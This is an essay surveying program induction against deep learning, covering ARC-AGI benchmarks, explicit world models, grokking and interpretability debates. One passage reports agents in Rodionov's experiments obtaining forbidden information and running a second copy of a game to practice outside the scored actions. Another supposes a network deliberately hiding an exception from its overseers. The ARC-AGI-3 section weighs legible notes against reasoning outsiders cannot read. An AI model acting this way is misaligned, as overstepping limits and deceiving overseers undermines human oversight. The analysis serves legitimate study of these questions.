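Schema differs from an ordinary coding tool in many ways besides its explicit program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tried to separate the effects of such differences on the same 25 games. All of his agents could run code. The first only had to keep a written description of how the game works. The second also had to maintain a working simulator, and the third also received regular prompts to simplify it. The fourth also got a fixed program structure and tools for checking the simulator against every recorded observation.

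Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator didn't reliably improve its score. Across four combinations of model and effort, the score changed by -0.6, +4.1, -7.7 and -2.8 points compared with the agent with the written description. The agent with all the additions always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, but it used roughly two to three times as many resources as the agent with the written description. Switching to a stronger model or allowing more effort often made a bigger difference than any of the additions.

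With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed every level and scored 95.97%, compared with 98.77% for the agent with a checked program. Zeng and colleagues' baseline scored only 62.3% with the same model and effort, also in Codex. The two setups use different prompts and handle failed attempts differently, so much of Schema's 34-point gain may come from how the system around the model is organized rather than from the code. Rodionov also ran each game only once per setting, and results can vary greatly. On one game, his most elaborate agent scored 4.76% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort but 100% with the weaker GPT-5.4 at the same effort.

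So developers may gain little performance by requiring an explicit world model, at least on games like these. Newer models also do well without a special harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. If explicit programs add only a few points and triple the cost, developers will need reasons other than performance to use them.

### A language model as the prior

The systems described so far use a language model to propose programs but don't calculate how probable each program is. Chan and Cotterell calculate this in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (November 2026). They show a language model a few examples and use the probability it assigns to a program as that program's prior. The learner can then request the correct output for an input it chooses.

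Different code can do the same thing, so the method groups programs that give the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs. It then requests the answer for the input expected to reduce uncertainty most. If programs with half of the probability predict one output and the rest predict another, the answer will eliminate half of the probability. The method stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

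If the right group starts with probability p, and every answer is certain to provide at least g bits of information, the number of questions is at most

(1/g) × log2(1/(2p)), rounded down, plus 1.

With one bit per answer, that is ten questions for p = 1/1,024 and 19 for p at one in a million. A second bound applies to a program that matches the right one on N random inputs. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new inputs of the same kind is at most (ln(1/q) + ln 20)/N, where q is the program's own prior. For q = 1/1,024 and N = 100, this is about 10%.

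Chan and Cotterell tested the method on 1,114 Python functions from the CodeARC benchmark, using six fairly small language models. With ten examples to start from, the best model recovered 41.5% of the functions, compared with 29.9% when it chose its own questions and decided when to stop. One model did worse with the new method, and most functions remained unsolved.

The prior was also overconfident. For every model, the group of programs with the highest prior probability was right far less often than that probability implied. The method can therefore stop too early, because a wrong group with a high prior wins if it happens to fit every answer. Chan and Cotterell add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated elsewhere.

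This weakens two of the hopes for program induction. First, an overconfident prior can lead a system to act when it should ask a person first. Second, anyone with access to the model can calculate the prior probability of a particular program, but the reasons for that probability are in the network's weights. The builders no longer choose the prior by designing a language and a rule for program length.

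Builders could regain some control through importance sampling, in which a language model proposes the programs but the builders' own prior determines their final weights. If two surviving programs have equal weight under that prior, but the model proposes one of them ten times as often, each copy of the rarer one counts ten times as much. However, reweighting cannot add a program that the model never proposes. Builders can also restrict what the model writes. FunSearch, for example, fixes everything except one function.

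### A language that only a network can run

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neural Language Interpreter, which learns its own programming language instead of writing Python. It receives only examples of inputs and outputs. One network turns the examples into a sequence of tokens, and another executes the tokens one at a time.

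On tasks that shift a list to the left, token 231 came to mean "shift by one" and token 476 "shift by two". The network was trained only on shifts of one to five places. To shift by eight, it used 231 four times and 476 twice.

The system can find such programs by gradient descent because each position in the program holds a blend of tokens during the search, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, and gradually shifts toward a single token. With this search, the system was right 99% of the time on shifts longer than any in training, and 91% of the time when it had to combine operations it had been trained on only separately. The other neural methods scored at most 3% and 29% on the same tests.

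These programs are compact and made of reusable parts, but they aren't readable, which was the motivation for using explicit programs. Token 231 means whatever the second network does with it, and Macfarlane and colleagues could interpret it only because they already knew the tasks. The system also runs the final program in its blended form, so a printed list of tokens only approximates what runs. The language is limited for now, since it has no branches ("if this, do that") and no operations with adjustable numbers.

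Language models may develop something similar to explicit programs in their notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model representing game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A person may be able to decipher such notes, but no program interpreter defines what they mean.

### What a readable program leaves out

Whether the proposer's opacity matters depends partly on what runs after the search ends. FunSearch also found rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, in this case as the items arrive. A company could use such a rule without the language model that wrote it, so an inspector who read the rule would have read everything that makes the decisions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that code like this is easier to deploy than a neural network, and that checking a network against a design specification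 is notoriously hard.

WorldCoder comes close to this because its planner can work with the finished program alone. WorldCoder needs the language model again only when the program has to change.

In Schema, the language model still decides what to investigate, sets the goals, chooses or writes the search procedure, and can act without a plan. The program only predicts what the game will do. Someone who read it would learn that the agent expects a key to turn blue, but not what the agent is trying to achieve or what it will do if the program is wrong.

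Rodionov's earlier experiments had this kind of problem. An agent could find out which game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practice without using up scored actions. Rodionov found one clear case of an agent getting information it wasn't supposed to have, and one apparent case of an agent using a second copy. A world model that describes only the game wouldn't reveal either. He solved the problem by isolating the agent from the internet and blocking second copies. An agent without an explicit program would need the same safeguards.

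Even when only the program remains, the network has chosen which program people inspect. In the word game, the rule "more a's than b's, unless the string has more than ten letters" would have passed all 12 practice questions and all eight quiz questions, because none of those strings was that long. A reader would notice the exception in a one-line rule, but might miss it in the more than 4,000 lines that PoE-World can produce. A network could introduce such an exception by accident, and one that had learned to deceive its overseers could do so deliberately, particularly if it knew the tests.

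Accidental failures are common when there are few examples. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use tasks such as turning "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that copies the first word after the comma gets this right, but it turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: New". Their method runs many candidate programs on the new inputs, finds an input on which the programs disagree, and asks a language model which output looks right. This improves accuracy considerably, but it also means that a neural network now selects the program as well as proposing the candidates.

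### Exact checkers and partial ones

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof even if nobody understands how the system that wrote it works. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades, and many of their proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote it and whether anyone understands it. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

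FunSearch's cap sets allow the same kind of certainty. Any two points in the grid determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check the set of 512 points by confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. But tests on sample problems can't establish how well FunSearch's bin-packing rules will do on every future delivery.

World models are even harder to check. A proof checker works because the theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish. Checking a world model completely would require an exact description of how the world responds in every situation, which would itself be a perfect world model. Rodionov's tools can therefore compare a program only with what the agent has observed so far, and he notes that a perfect match doesn't establish that the program will be right about anything else. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, another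 2026 survey, lists formal verification among the advantages of world models written as code. Formal verification can prove, for instance, that such a program never predicts two players in the same place, but what it proves about the program may not be true of the world.

One of Schema's games had stations where the player could refuel. In a version of Schema without step-by-step checks, the agent's program treated the stations as reusable, and the agent committed to a 43-step plan that relied on returning to one. The station disappeared as soon as the player left it on the first step, but the agent continued for another 42 steps and ran out of energy. The full version of Schema would have stopped after the first step. That is enough in a game that can be restarted, but it would not be enough if the first wrong prediction concerned something irreversible, because Schema checks each prediction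 only after the agent has acted.

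## How far explicit induction trails deep learning, and why

Schema, WorldCoder and FunSearch all get their programs from a language model, so their scores can't show whether program induction could replace deep learning. Answering that question requires testing a system with no neural network on the same problems as neural networks. Such tests are rare, and most use puzzles or short programming exercises.

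### Colored grids: ARC-AGI-2

AlexNot, which uses hand-written hints to search for short grid-editing programs, solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that Case and Danger gave it. In December 2026, Frieder's system reached 87.22% with an open-source language model on four small GPUs.

The two systems attempted different puzzles. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the benchmark has 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden ones, half "semi-private" and half private. AlexNot's score is for the public tasks. Frieder's comes from the leaderboard that contestants see during the competition, which uses the semi-private tasks. The two sets seem to be about equally hard, at least for a solver that its developer hasn't tuned to the public tasks. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that one solver scored 76.11% on the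 public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. That difference of about three points is small compared with the 74-point gap between the two systems.

Most of that gap opened in a year and a half. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), lists scores from May 2025 for both approaches. Icecuber, a 2020 contest winner that searches combinations of hand-written grid operations, got 17.0% on the first version of the benchmark and 1.6% on the second. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 53.0% and 3.0%. The paper doesn't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so both approaches had more or less failed on the second version. By the end of 2025 the best contest entry had scored 24%, and a year later Faisal reported the winning 91.25%.

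Comparing AlexNot with a 176-billion-parameter model trained on much of the internet is a little unfair. A network with no pretraining is a closer match. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one GPU. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC and 7% on the second. AlexNot scores higher on the second, but its designers had built in the concepts that the puzzles use, while Vakde was testing how far a network could get with as little of that help as possible. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, again trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%. Faisal doesn't specify its training data, which makes a big difference because many entrants generate huge numbers of practice puzzles.

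| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | Search over hand-written operations | 1.6% |
| o3 | Pretrained reasoning model | 3.0% |
| Vakde's transformer | Small network trained only on ARC puzzles | 7% |
| AlexNot | Evolutionary search with hand-written hints | 13.33% |
| 76-million-parameter model | Network trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Frieder's system | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% |

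AlexNot needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, far less than the contest allows, which is twelve hours on four GPUs for all 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes of all four GPUs for each. Using the extra time probably wouldn't help AlexNot catch up by much. In a language with 20 operations, 400 times as much computing lets an exhaustive search go only two steps deeper. AlexNot's search is cleverer than that, but the number of possible programs still multiplies with each added step.

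The table doesn't show that explicit programs are useless, because both AlexNot and Frieder's system, which beat it by 74 points, look for programs that reproduce the examples. In Frieder's system, several agents write grid-transforming programs in separate workspaces, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Its network is far better at generating candidate programs than AlexNot is. Frieder attributes the score to many choices about how to design, train and run the system, none of them a "silver bullet".

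### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

No program inductor without a neural network has a score on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Case and Danger only sketch designs for a version of AlexNot that could play these games.

Language models' scores have meanwhile risen from almost zero to almost 100%. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outsiders can't read.

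The 37-point gap doesn't by itself show how much performance is lost by making a model legible for safety. Some of the gap could come from knowledge the model couldn't put into notes, but the setups differ in other ways. The adapter also condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work. In the standard harness, the model loses whatever it didn't write down and has to work it out again. The costs suggest that this happened often.

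| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

With only notes, the model cost more to run and scored lower, and its score depended heavily on reasoning effort at each step. When the adapter kept its reasoning, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". When both setups solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

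OpenAI had already seen this with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the gain to retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings just described. The company obviously prefers the higher number and recommends its own interface as the remedy, but its explanation fits the costs above. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol therefore mixes two tests, because Sol got its score in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times as high.

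Measuring how much legibility lowers scores would require giving a model the same amount of memory in both conditions and varying only whether a person could read it. Nobody seems to have done this. Other results suggest that the loss, if there is one, is well below 37 points. In the same standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2%, according to Faisal. Frieder's agents, running on a single GPU, keep their confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the competition leaderboard. Schema's agents have to write each game's rules as a program, and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 98.98% with a pair of Claude models and 95.35% with Sol. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger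 model or more effort, and the better result counted. They also come from the public games, where Sol without Schema had scored 13.33%, compared with 7.78% on the semi-private ones. In all these systems, the model could also use private reasoning as well as its files, at least for a while.

Astra wrote logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to track the game's state and plan moves. These rules amounted to what ARC Prize calls compact symbolic world models. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A neural network that does well on this benchmark may therefore end up doing a form of program induction in a language it invented.

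### A guessing game with and without the right language

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) comes closer to isolating what explicit search lacks. It uses a version of Zendo, a board game in which one player thinks of a rule and the others try to guess it. The computer shows the agent two pictures of colored blocks, wedges and pyramids, one that follows the hidden rule ("an odd number of pieces", for example) and one that breaks it. The agent then designs a new scene and predicts whether it follows the rule. If the prediction is correct, the agent may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the computer shows it a counterexample. The agent wins if it states a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one after seeing at most 30 examples.

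Three kinds of agents played 28 games, each with four vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures). The first kind asked the model what to do. The second had the model propose hypotheses and weighed them by sequential Monte Carlo, the particle method used earlier to locate the robot. The third had the model describe the pictures, then searched for a program in a general-purpose rule language.

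| Percentage of games won | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.7 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Model plus weighted hypotheses | 14.3 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Model plus program search | 17.9 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 11.4 |

Adding explicit structure sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and no combination won much more than a third of the games. People won 73.3% of a smaller set of six. But a fourth agent, the "oracle", won 92.1%. It also used program search, but it was given a vision model trained on these scenes and the language in which the researchers had written the rules. That language couldn't express one of the 28 rules, so the oracle won nearly every game it could have won.

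Given the right building blocks and a clean description of each picture, a program inductor beat every neural agent by more than 55 points, so search wasn't the weak point. The neural agents were mid-sized models on modest settings, and stronger ones would presumably narrow the gap. Without those building blocks and descriptions, the inductor did no better than a language model guessing. In the oracle setup, people supplied everything except the answer, which is an extreme version of AlexNot's situation.

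The study also shows that predictive accuracy can be misleading. With Qwen3.8, the agent that weighed hypotheses correctly predicted the results of 80.7% of its own experiments but won 15.7% of its games. People got 53.9% of their predictions right. A good experimenter should be wrong about half the time, because an experiment with a predictable result provides very little information. The model-based agents' experiments were less informative than scenes generated at random.

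### Programming exercises

Genetic programming, an older way to search for programs without a neural network, evolves a population of candidates much as AlexNot does. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared one such system, PushGP, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 programming tasks of moderate difficulty, such as returning the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the training examples and 2,000 further tests.

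Neither genetic programming nor GPT-4o was clearly better. Several tasks were solved by only one of them, and together they solved 23 of the 25 when GPT-4o was given both a description and examples. In the group's earlier work, where both had only examples, genetic programming solved more tasks, and GPT-4o did well mainly on exercises that are common online, as one would expect if it was partly recalling solutions.

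This is the best result for network-free induction outside a purpose-built language, but it is dated. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got one attempt at each program and could not run it, while a single run of PushGP could try up to 1.2 million programs. However, training GPT-4o used far more computing than PushGP did, and Hernandez and colleagues left equalizing that for later. Today's coding agents test and correct their own programs, so the comparison would probably look very different now, although nobody appears to have repeated it.

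### Text

The logarithmic loss used earlier to score forecasts also measures compressed file size. A symbol to which a predictor gave probability p takes -log2(p) bits to store, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Any two ways of predicting text can therefore be compared directly by using them to compress the same text.

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed three English texts with two standard programs, gzip and zstd, and with several sizes of the language model Qwen3. Scores are in bits per byte, which for English is nearly the same as bits per character, and uncompressed text takes 8.

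| | gzip | zstd | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles from 2026 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A papal encyclical from May 2026 | 2.74 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

On the news articles, zstd did as well as a predictor that gives the correct next character about an 18% chance, and the larger Qwen3 did as well as one that gives it a 66% chance. The first two texts appeared after Greene's models finished training, so the models can't have memorized them. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, the larger Qwen3's advantage over zstd shrinks from a factor of four to less than two.

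The table exaggerates how far explicit methods trail, because gzip and zstd mainly exploit repeated strings and hardly count as program inductors. Context-tree weighting, which averages over many rules for predicting the next bit, usually predicts text better than they do. But it would still start each file with no information about English, and most of Qwen3's lead must come from its training text.

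That knowledge takes up space, because anyone decompressing the file also needs the model. With its weights included, the smaller Qwen3 needs 4,801 bits per byte for the news articles, about 600 times as many as leaving them uncompressed. Greene estimates that it would break even with zstd at about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text. Does this make a network a hopelessly long hypothesis by Solomonoff's standard, which favors shorter programs?

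A network with billions of weights can be a good compressor if it learns fast enough, because the receiver can reproduce the weights from a short training program and the data, so the sender doesn't have to transmit them. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with its network, the receiver decodes the batch, and both train on it in exactly the same way, so their networks remain identical for the next batch. The total message length is the sum of the network's losses on each batch before training on it, plus the length of the training program.

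### Work with no score to compare

Most of what people use AI for doesn't appear in any of these comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in software engineering, professional work, web browsing and the use of ordinary computer programs. It also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. No program inductor that works without a language model seems to have a comparable result on any of these, or on translating, summarizing or answering questions in ordinary language. In software, the closest results are from DreamCoder and PushGP, which can solve short exercises.

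Explicit induction can't be scored on most of the tasks that deep learning handles, because nobody can set up the test. A program inductor needs examples of inputs and outputs, and a language of operations to search in. A request like "find out why this website is slow and fix it" comes with no examples, and no one has written down the operations needed to understand it.

### Gradient descent as a search for programs

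People supplied the building blocks in FlashFill and AlexNot, and the search in ZendoWorld succeeded once people had supplied them there too. Neural networks develop their own building blocks. Many researchers at the large AI companies, and many who study the insides of networks, hypothesize that gradient descent is itself a practical search for programs. If so, networks succeed because simple mechanisms explain most data, as Solomonoff's ideal predicts, and they avoid the astronomical amount of computation needed to try programs one by one.

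The best evidence comes from small networks whose inner workings researchers have analyzed. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained one to add two numbers "modulo 113", which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did no better than chance on the rest, as if it had stored a table of answers. After much more training, it went from chance to nearly perfect on the sums it hadn't seen, over a few thousand steps. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

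What had changed was the method. The network had come to represent each number as an angle, so that going around the circle once corresponds to 113. It combined the angles of the two inputs a and b by trigonometric identities, and gave each possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b - c)/113)

for a handful of whole numbers k. For the right answer, a + b - c is 0 or 113, so every one of these cosines equals 1. For 60 + 70 and the wrong answer 18, the cosine is 0.998 with k = 1, which is barely distinguishable, but 0.71 with k = 14 and -0.37 with k = 35. Added together, they single out 17. Nobody had told the network about angles, and the researchers could confirm each step in its weights.

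Larger networks contain pieces that look similar. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It gets its input from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn build on detectors for simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors for many different objects, much as DreamCoder reuses the functions in its library.

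These cases show that gradient descent can find an algorithm made of parts, and that in at least one case the network handles new inputs because of that algorithm. They don't show that this happens throughout a large language model, since researchers have published the parts they managed to understand. They also don't explain why gradient descent would arrive at a short algorithm rather than a table of answers that fits the training data equally well.

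### Why simple rules might win

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses a possible explanation that Lucius had sketched on slides for a talk. It begins with ordinary programs. If every program is exactly 20 bits long and ignores any bits it doesn't need, a rule that needs 10 bits leaves the other 10 free, so 2^10 = 1,024 programs implement it. A rule that needs 13 bits has 128 programs, and one that needs 16 has 16. These numbers are in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1, the same as the prior for the three rules for 2, 4, 8 in the first example. Someone who picked 20-bit programs at random and kept those that fit the data would therefore favor short rules without measuring their length.

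The next step in the argument replaces bits with a network's weights. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary without changing what the network does, while a complicated function requires most of them to have particular values. Simple functions therefore occupy much more of the space of possible weights. If training's chance of ending in a region is roughly proportional to the region's size, it will tend to find simple functions that fit the data. That would make training what Lucius calls a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction.

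Lucius insists that this story is oversimplified and involves a lot of hand-waving. Its "if" is a gap, because gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random. It moves in small steps that each have to improve the fit, so it can't find a simple function that no such path leads to. Dmitry thinks that whether training can find a function matters even more than how simple the function is, and Lucius agrees that the slides leave this out.

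Parity is the standard example. Suppose each input is a row of 100 random zeros and ones, and the answer is whether ten particular positions contain an odd number of ones. The rule is very short. With a little over 100 examples, a computer can find the ten positions by solving simultaneous equations. But a rule that uses nine of the correct positions is right only half the time, the same as a coin flip, so nothing tells the learner that it is getting close. As Dmitry says, the most compact solution is provably out of reach for a network trained in the usual way. (A network that already had some grasp of logic might think of the equations instead.)

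Program search faces the same obstacle, and gradient descent doesn't remove it. If the hypothesis is right, deep learning has pulled ahead because language, images and games are mostly unlike parity. For example, a half-learned grammar predicts text better than none, and each small improvement to the grammar makes the predictions slightly better. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has derived it from more basic principles.

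Kaarel doubts that it covers everything. Kaarel argues that people don't arrive at a new mathematical concept by making small changes to an old one, and that wheels have been very hard for evolution to produce. Lucius replies that a mind can change in small steps each second and still end up far from where it started, since what it has learned also determines which problem it tries next. The AI-written proofs of 2026 somewhat support Lucius, because systems that owe their abilities to gradient descent have now settled famous open problems. But they did so by reasoning at length after training, which is also Kaarel's point.

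### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to connect program induction and deep learning more directly. They generated random programs for a simple general-purpose machine, ran them for a limited time, and trained networks to predict their output one symbol at a time.

The sequence 2, 4, 8 illustrates why this should work. If the programs come up in proportion to 2^(-length), then of every 73 training sequences that start with 2, 4, 8 and follow one of the three rules, about 64 continue with 16, eight with 14 and one with 2. A network minimizes its average loss on these sequences by predicting 16, 14 and 2 with probabilities of 88%, 11% and 1%, which are the posterior probabilities from the table in the first section. A perfectly trained network would thus make the same forecasts as a learner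 that keeps a list of programs and weighs each one, but it wouldn't have to contain the list.

Real networks only approximate Solomonoff's ideal forecasts. In the experiments, larger networks predicted the outputs better, and some of what they learned carried over to sequences from other sources. Nobody can say exactly how close they came to the ideal, because the ideal forecasts can't be computed. The experiments also used only programs that produce output quickly. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is very different from the output of random programs, so the experiments show what a network can learn to do but not what GPT-6 Astra is doing.

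### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet doesn't accept that gradient descent is a good enough search method. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to develop program synthesis as a route to general AI. The company aims to explain data with the most concise symbolic model available instead of a large fitted function. It plans to find that model by "symbolic descent", a search that would do for symbols roughly what gradient descent does for weights.

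The case for explicit induction rests on how little data and computing a concise model needs, as in Chollet's addition example and AlexNot's puzzle solutions. If this efficiency extended to harder problems, today's networks would look very wasteful. But searching for programs by descent requires partial credit for programs that are nearly correct. AlexNot's compression score provides some partial credit for programs that work on colored grids. A general method would have to provide it for programs about anything, including cases such as parity, where no partial credit exists.

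Ndea doesn't appear to have published a benchmark score for symbolic descent, so it can't yet be compared with the systems above. Chollet's earlier, more modest proposal has done well. In 2024 Knoop and Chollet recommended using deep learning to guide a search over programs. Frieder's entry, in which a language model writes the programs and a computer tests them, is close to that proposal.

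## Whether learned programs are easier to understand than networks

When AlexNot or one of Frieder's agents solves a puzzle, it produces a program that a person can read. But "understanding the system" can mean understanding its learning algorithm, the hypothesis the algorithm arrived at, or the behavior the hypothesis produces when it runs. A person can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

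Explicit induction's learning algorithm is no easier to understand than deep learning's, since Levin search and gradient descent each fit on a page. Byrnes asked whether "tires are usually black" is in the source code, to make the point that if the system learns such facts for itself, people can learn little about them from a clear learning algorithm. Kaarel compares this to knowing the starting state and physical laws of a universe, which is far from understanding the life that arises in it. The comparison with neural networks therefore depends on whether people can read the learned hypothesis, and how much of its behavior they can work out by reading it.

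### What the labels contribute

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that explicit models are no easier to read than networks. The example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, either of these makes the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks clear because its variables are named, but the calculations never use the names. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If random strings replace the names, the model makes the same predictions, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and argues that people are no better at doing this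 for an unlabeled node than for a neuron.

Labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program inductor creates a variable that is true whenever a camera sees umbrellas, and somebody names it "raining". The program will do well in a rainy city and badly on a sunny beach, and the name will make the mistake harder to spot. Wentworth thinks ordinary software has the same problem, since variables often stop matching their names. He even considers it lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabeled neuron means.

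One commenter objected that structure matters too. Discovering that a neural network performs Bayesian inference over a large web of variables would be a huge advance, even if researchers couldn't name any of the variables. Someone who builds a system to do Bayesian inference knows from the start that it works this way. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

xuan, a PhD student at MIT who works on probabilistic programming, makes a similar distinction between structural interpretability and naming interpretability. A learned program can have the first without the second if people designed the language out of meaningful parts. A time-series formula built from trends, cycles and change points is an example. To find out whether the model treats sales as seasonal, one can look for a cycle in the formula. As for names, xuan points to work in which language models restore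 sensible names to deliberately scrambled code.

The essayist Gwern suggested that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. xuan replied with three counterexamples: the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, yet people use, inspect and change them.

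Byrnes conceded that "useful" was too strong and changed the claim to "too simple to be sufficient for AGI", meaning AI with at least the general abilities of a person. Such a system would need a model of nearly everything, including the color of tires, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when a certain inequality might help with a math problem. That model could be a billion times more complicated than BPL's model of handwritten characters, and it is unclear who would supply English names for parts of it such as the intuitions a great physicist uses.

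xuan's examples do show that a very large explicit model can stay legible. But people wrote all three, naming things as they went, and xuan acknowledges that program synthesis is still in its infancy at doing the same. A game engine also leaves out most of what Byrnes is worried about. It contains general rules for motion and light, while artists supply the trees, streets and faces.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Byrnes takes a position between the two. He says a probabilistic program is obviously easier to understand than a neural network if it does a task with five unlabeled numbers instead of 5,000, but nobody can read either if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. Elsewhere he compares an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one that has five million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names, and concludes that the Python would be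 only slightly less inscrutable.

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for building a readable world model, is more optimistic and cites human minds as proof that such a model can exist. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they know an enormous amount because they divide things into parts that are simple given the parts they already understand. They divide biology, for example, into cells, tissues and organs. A world model organized this way would still be hard to read, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, but no single step would be beyond a person. The argument's weak point is that people can't articulate much of what they know, such as how they recognize a friend's face. The proposal concedes in a footnote that parts of our own models may be open only to intuition, but argues that a world model as understandable as ours would be good enough.

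### Wyeth's arguments

Byrnes's argument is about how complicated the world is, while Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* is about learning itself. Wyeth expects even a short, elegant algorithm to become unreadable as it improves. Wyeth calls the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification, and its arguments vary in strength.

Trained transformers are complicated even though the algorithms for training and running them are fairly simple, and researchers have become more pessimistic about understanding these models completely. This can't show that other methods would also produce systems that are as hard to understand.

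The second is a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006, which builds on Putnam's trick of running a predictor and doing the opposite. Suppose a predictor is 10,000 bits long. A program that runs it and always outputs the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability needs those 10,000 bits plus a short wrapper of, say, 200. This program produces a sequence of complexity at most 10,200 bits that the predictor always gets wrong. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be nearly a million bits long. Wyeth applies this to language models. The training algorithm is simple, but the trained model, which learns from a user's prompt, is complex.

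The theorem is sound, but it applies only to predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to some complexity. A very short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by only zeros, a predictor that always predicts zero will make no mistakes after the random digits end. More importantly, something complex can still be easy to read, like an encyclopedia, which contains hundreds of millions of bits.

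Wyeth next tries to close that gap with an argument about compression. A file that nobody can compress further looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow more compression. If learning is compression, what a very good learner has learned will look like noise to everybody else, though the right machine can execute it.

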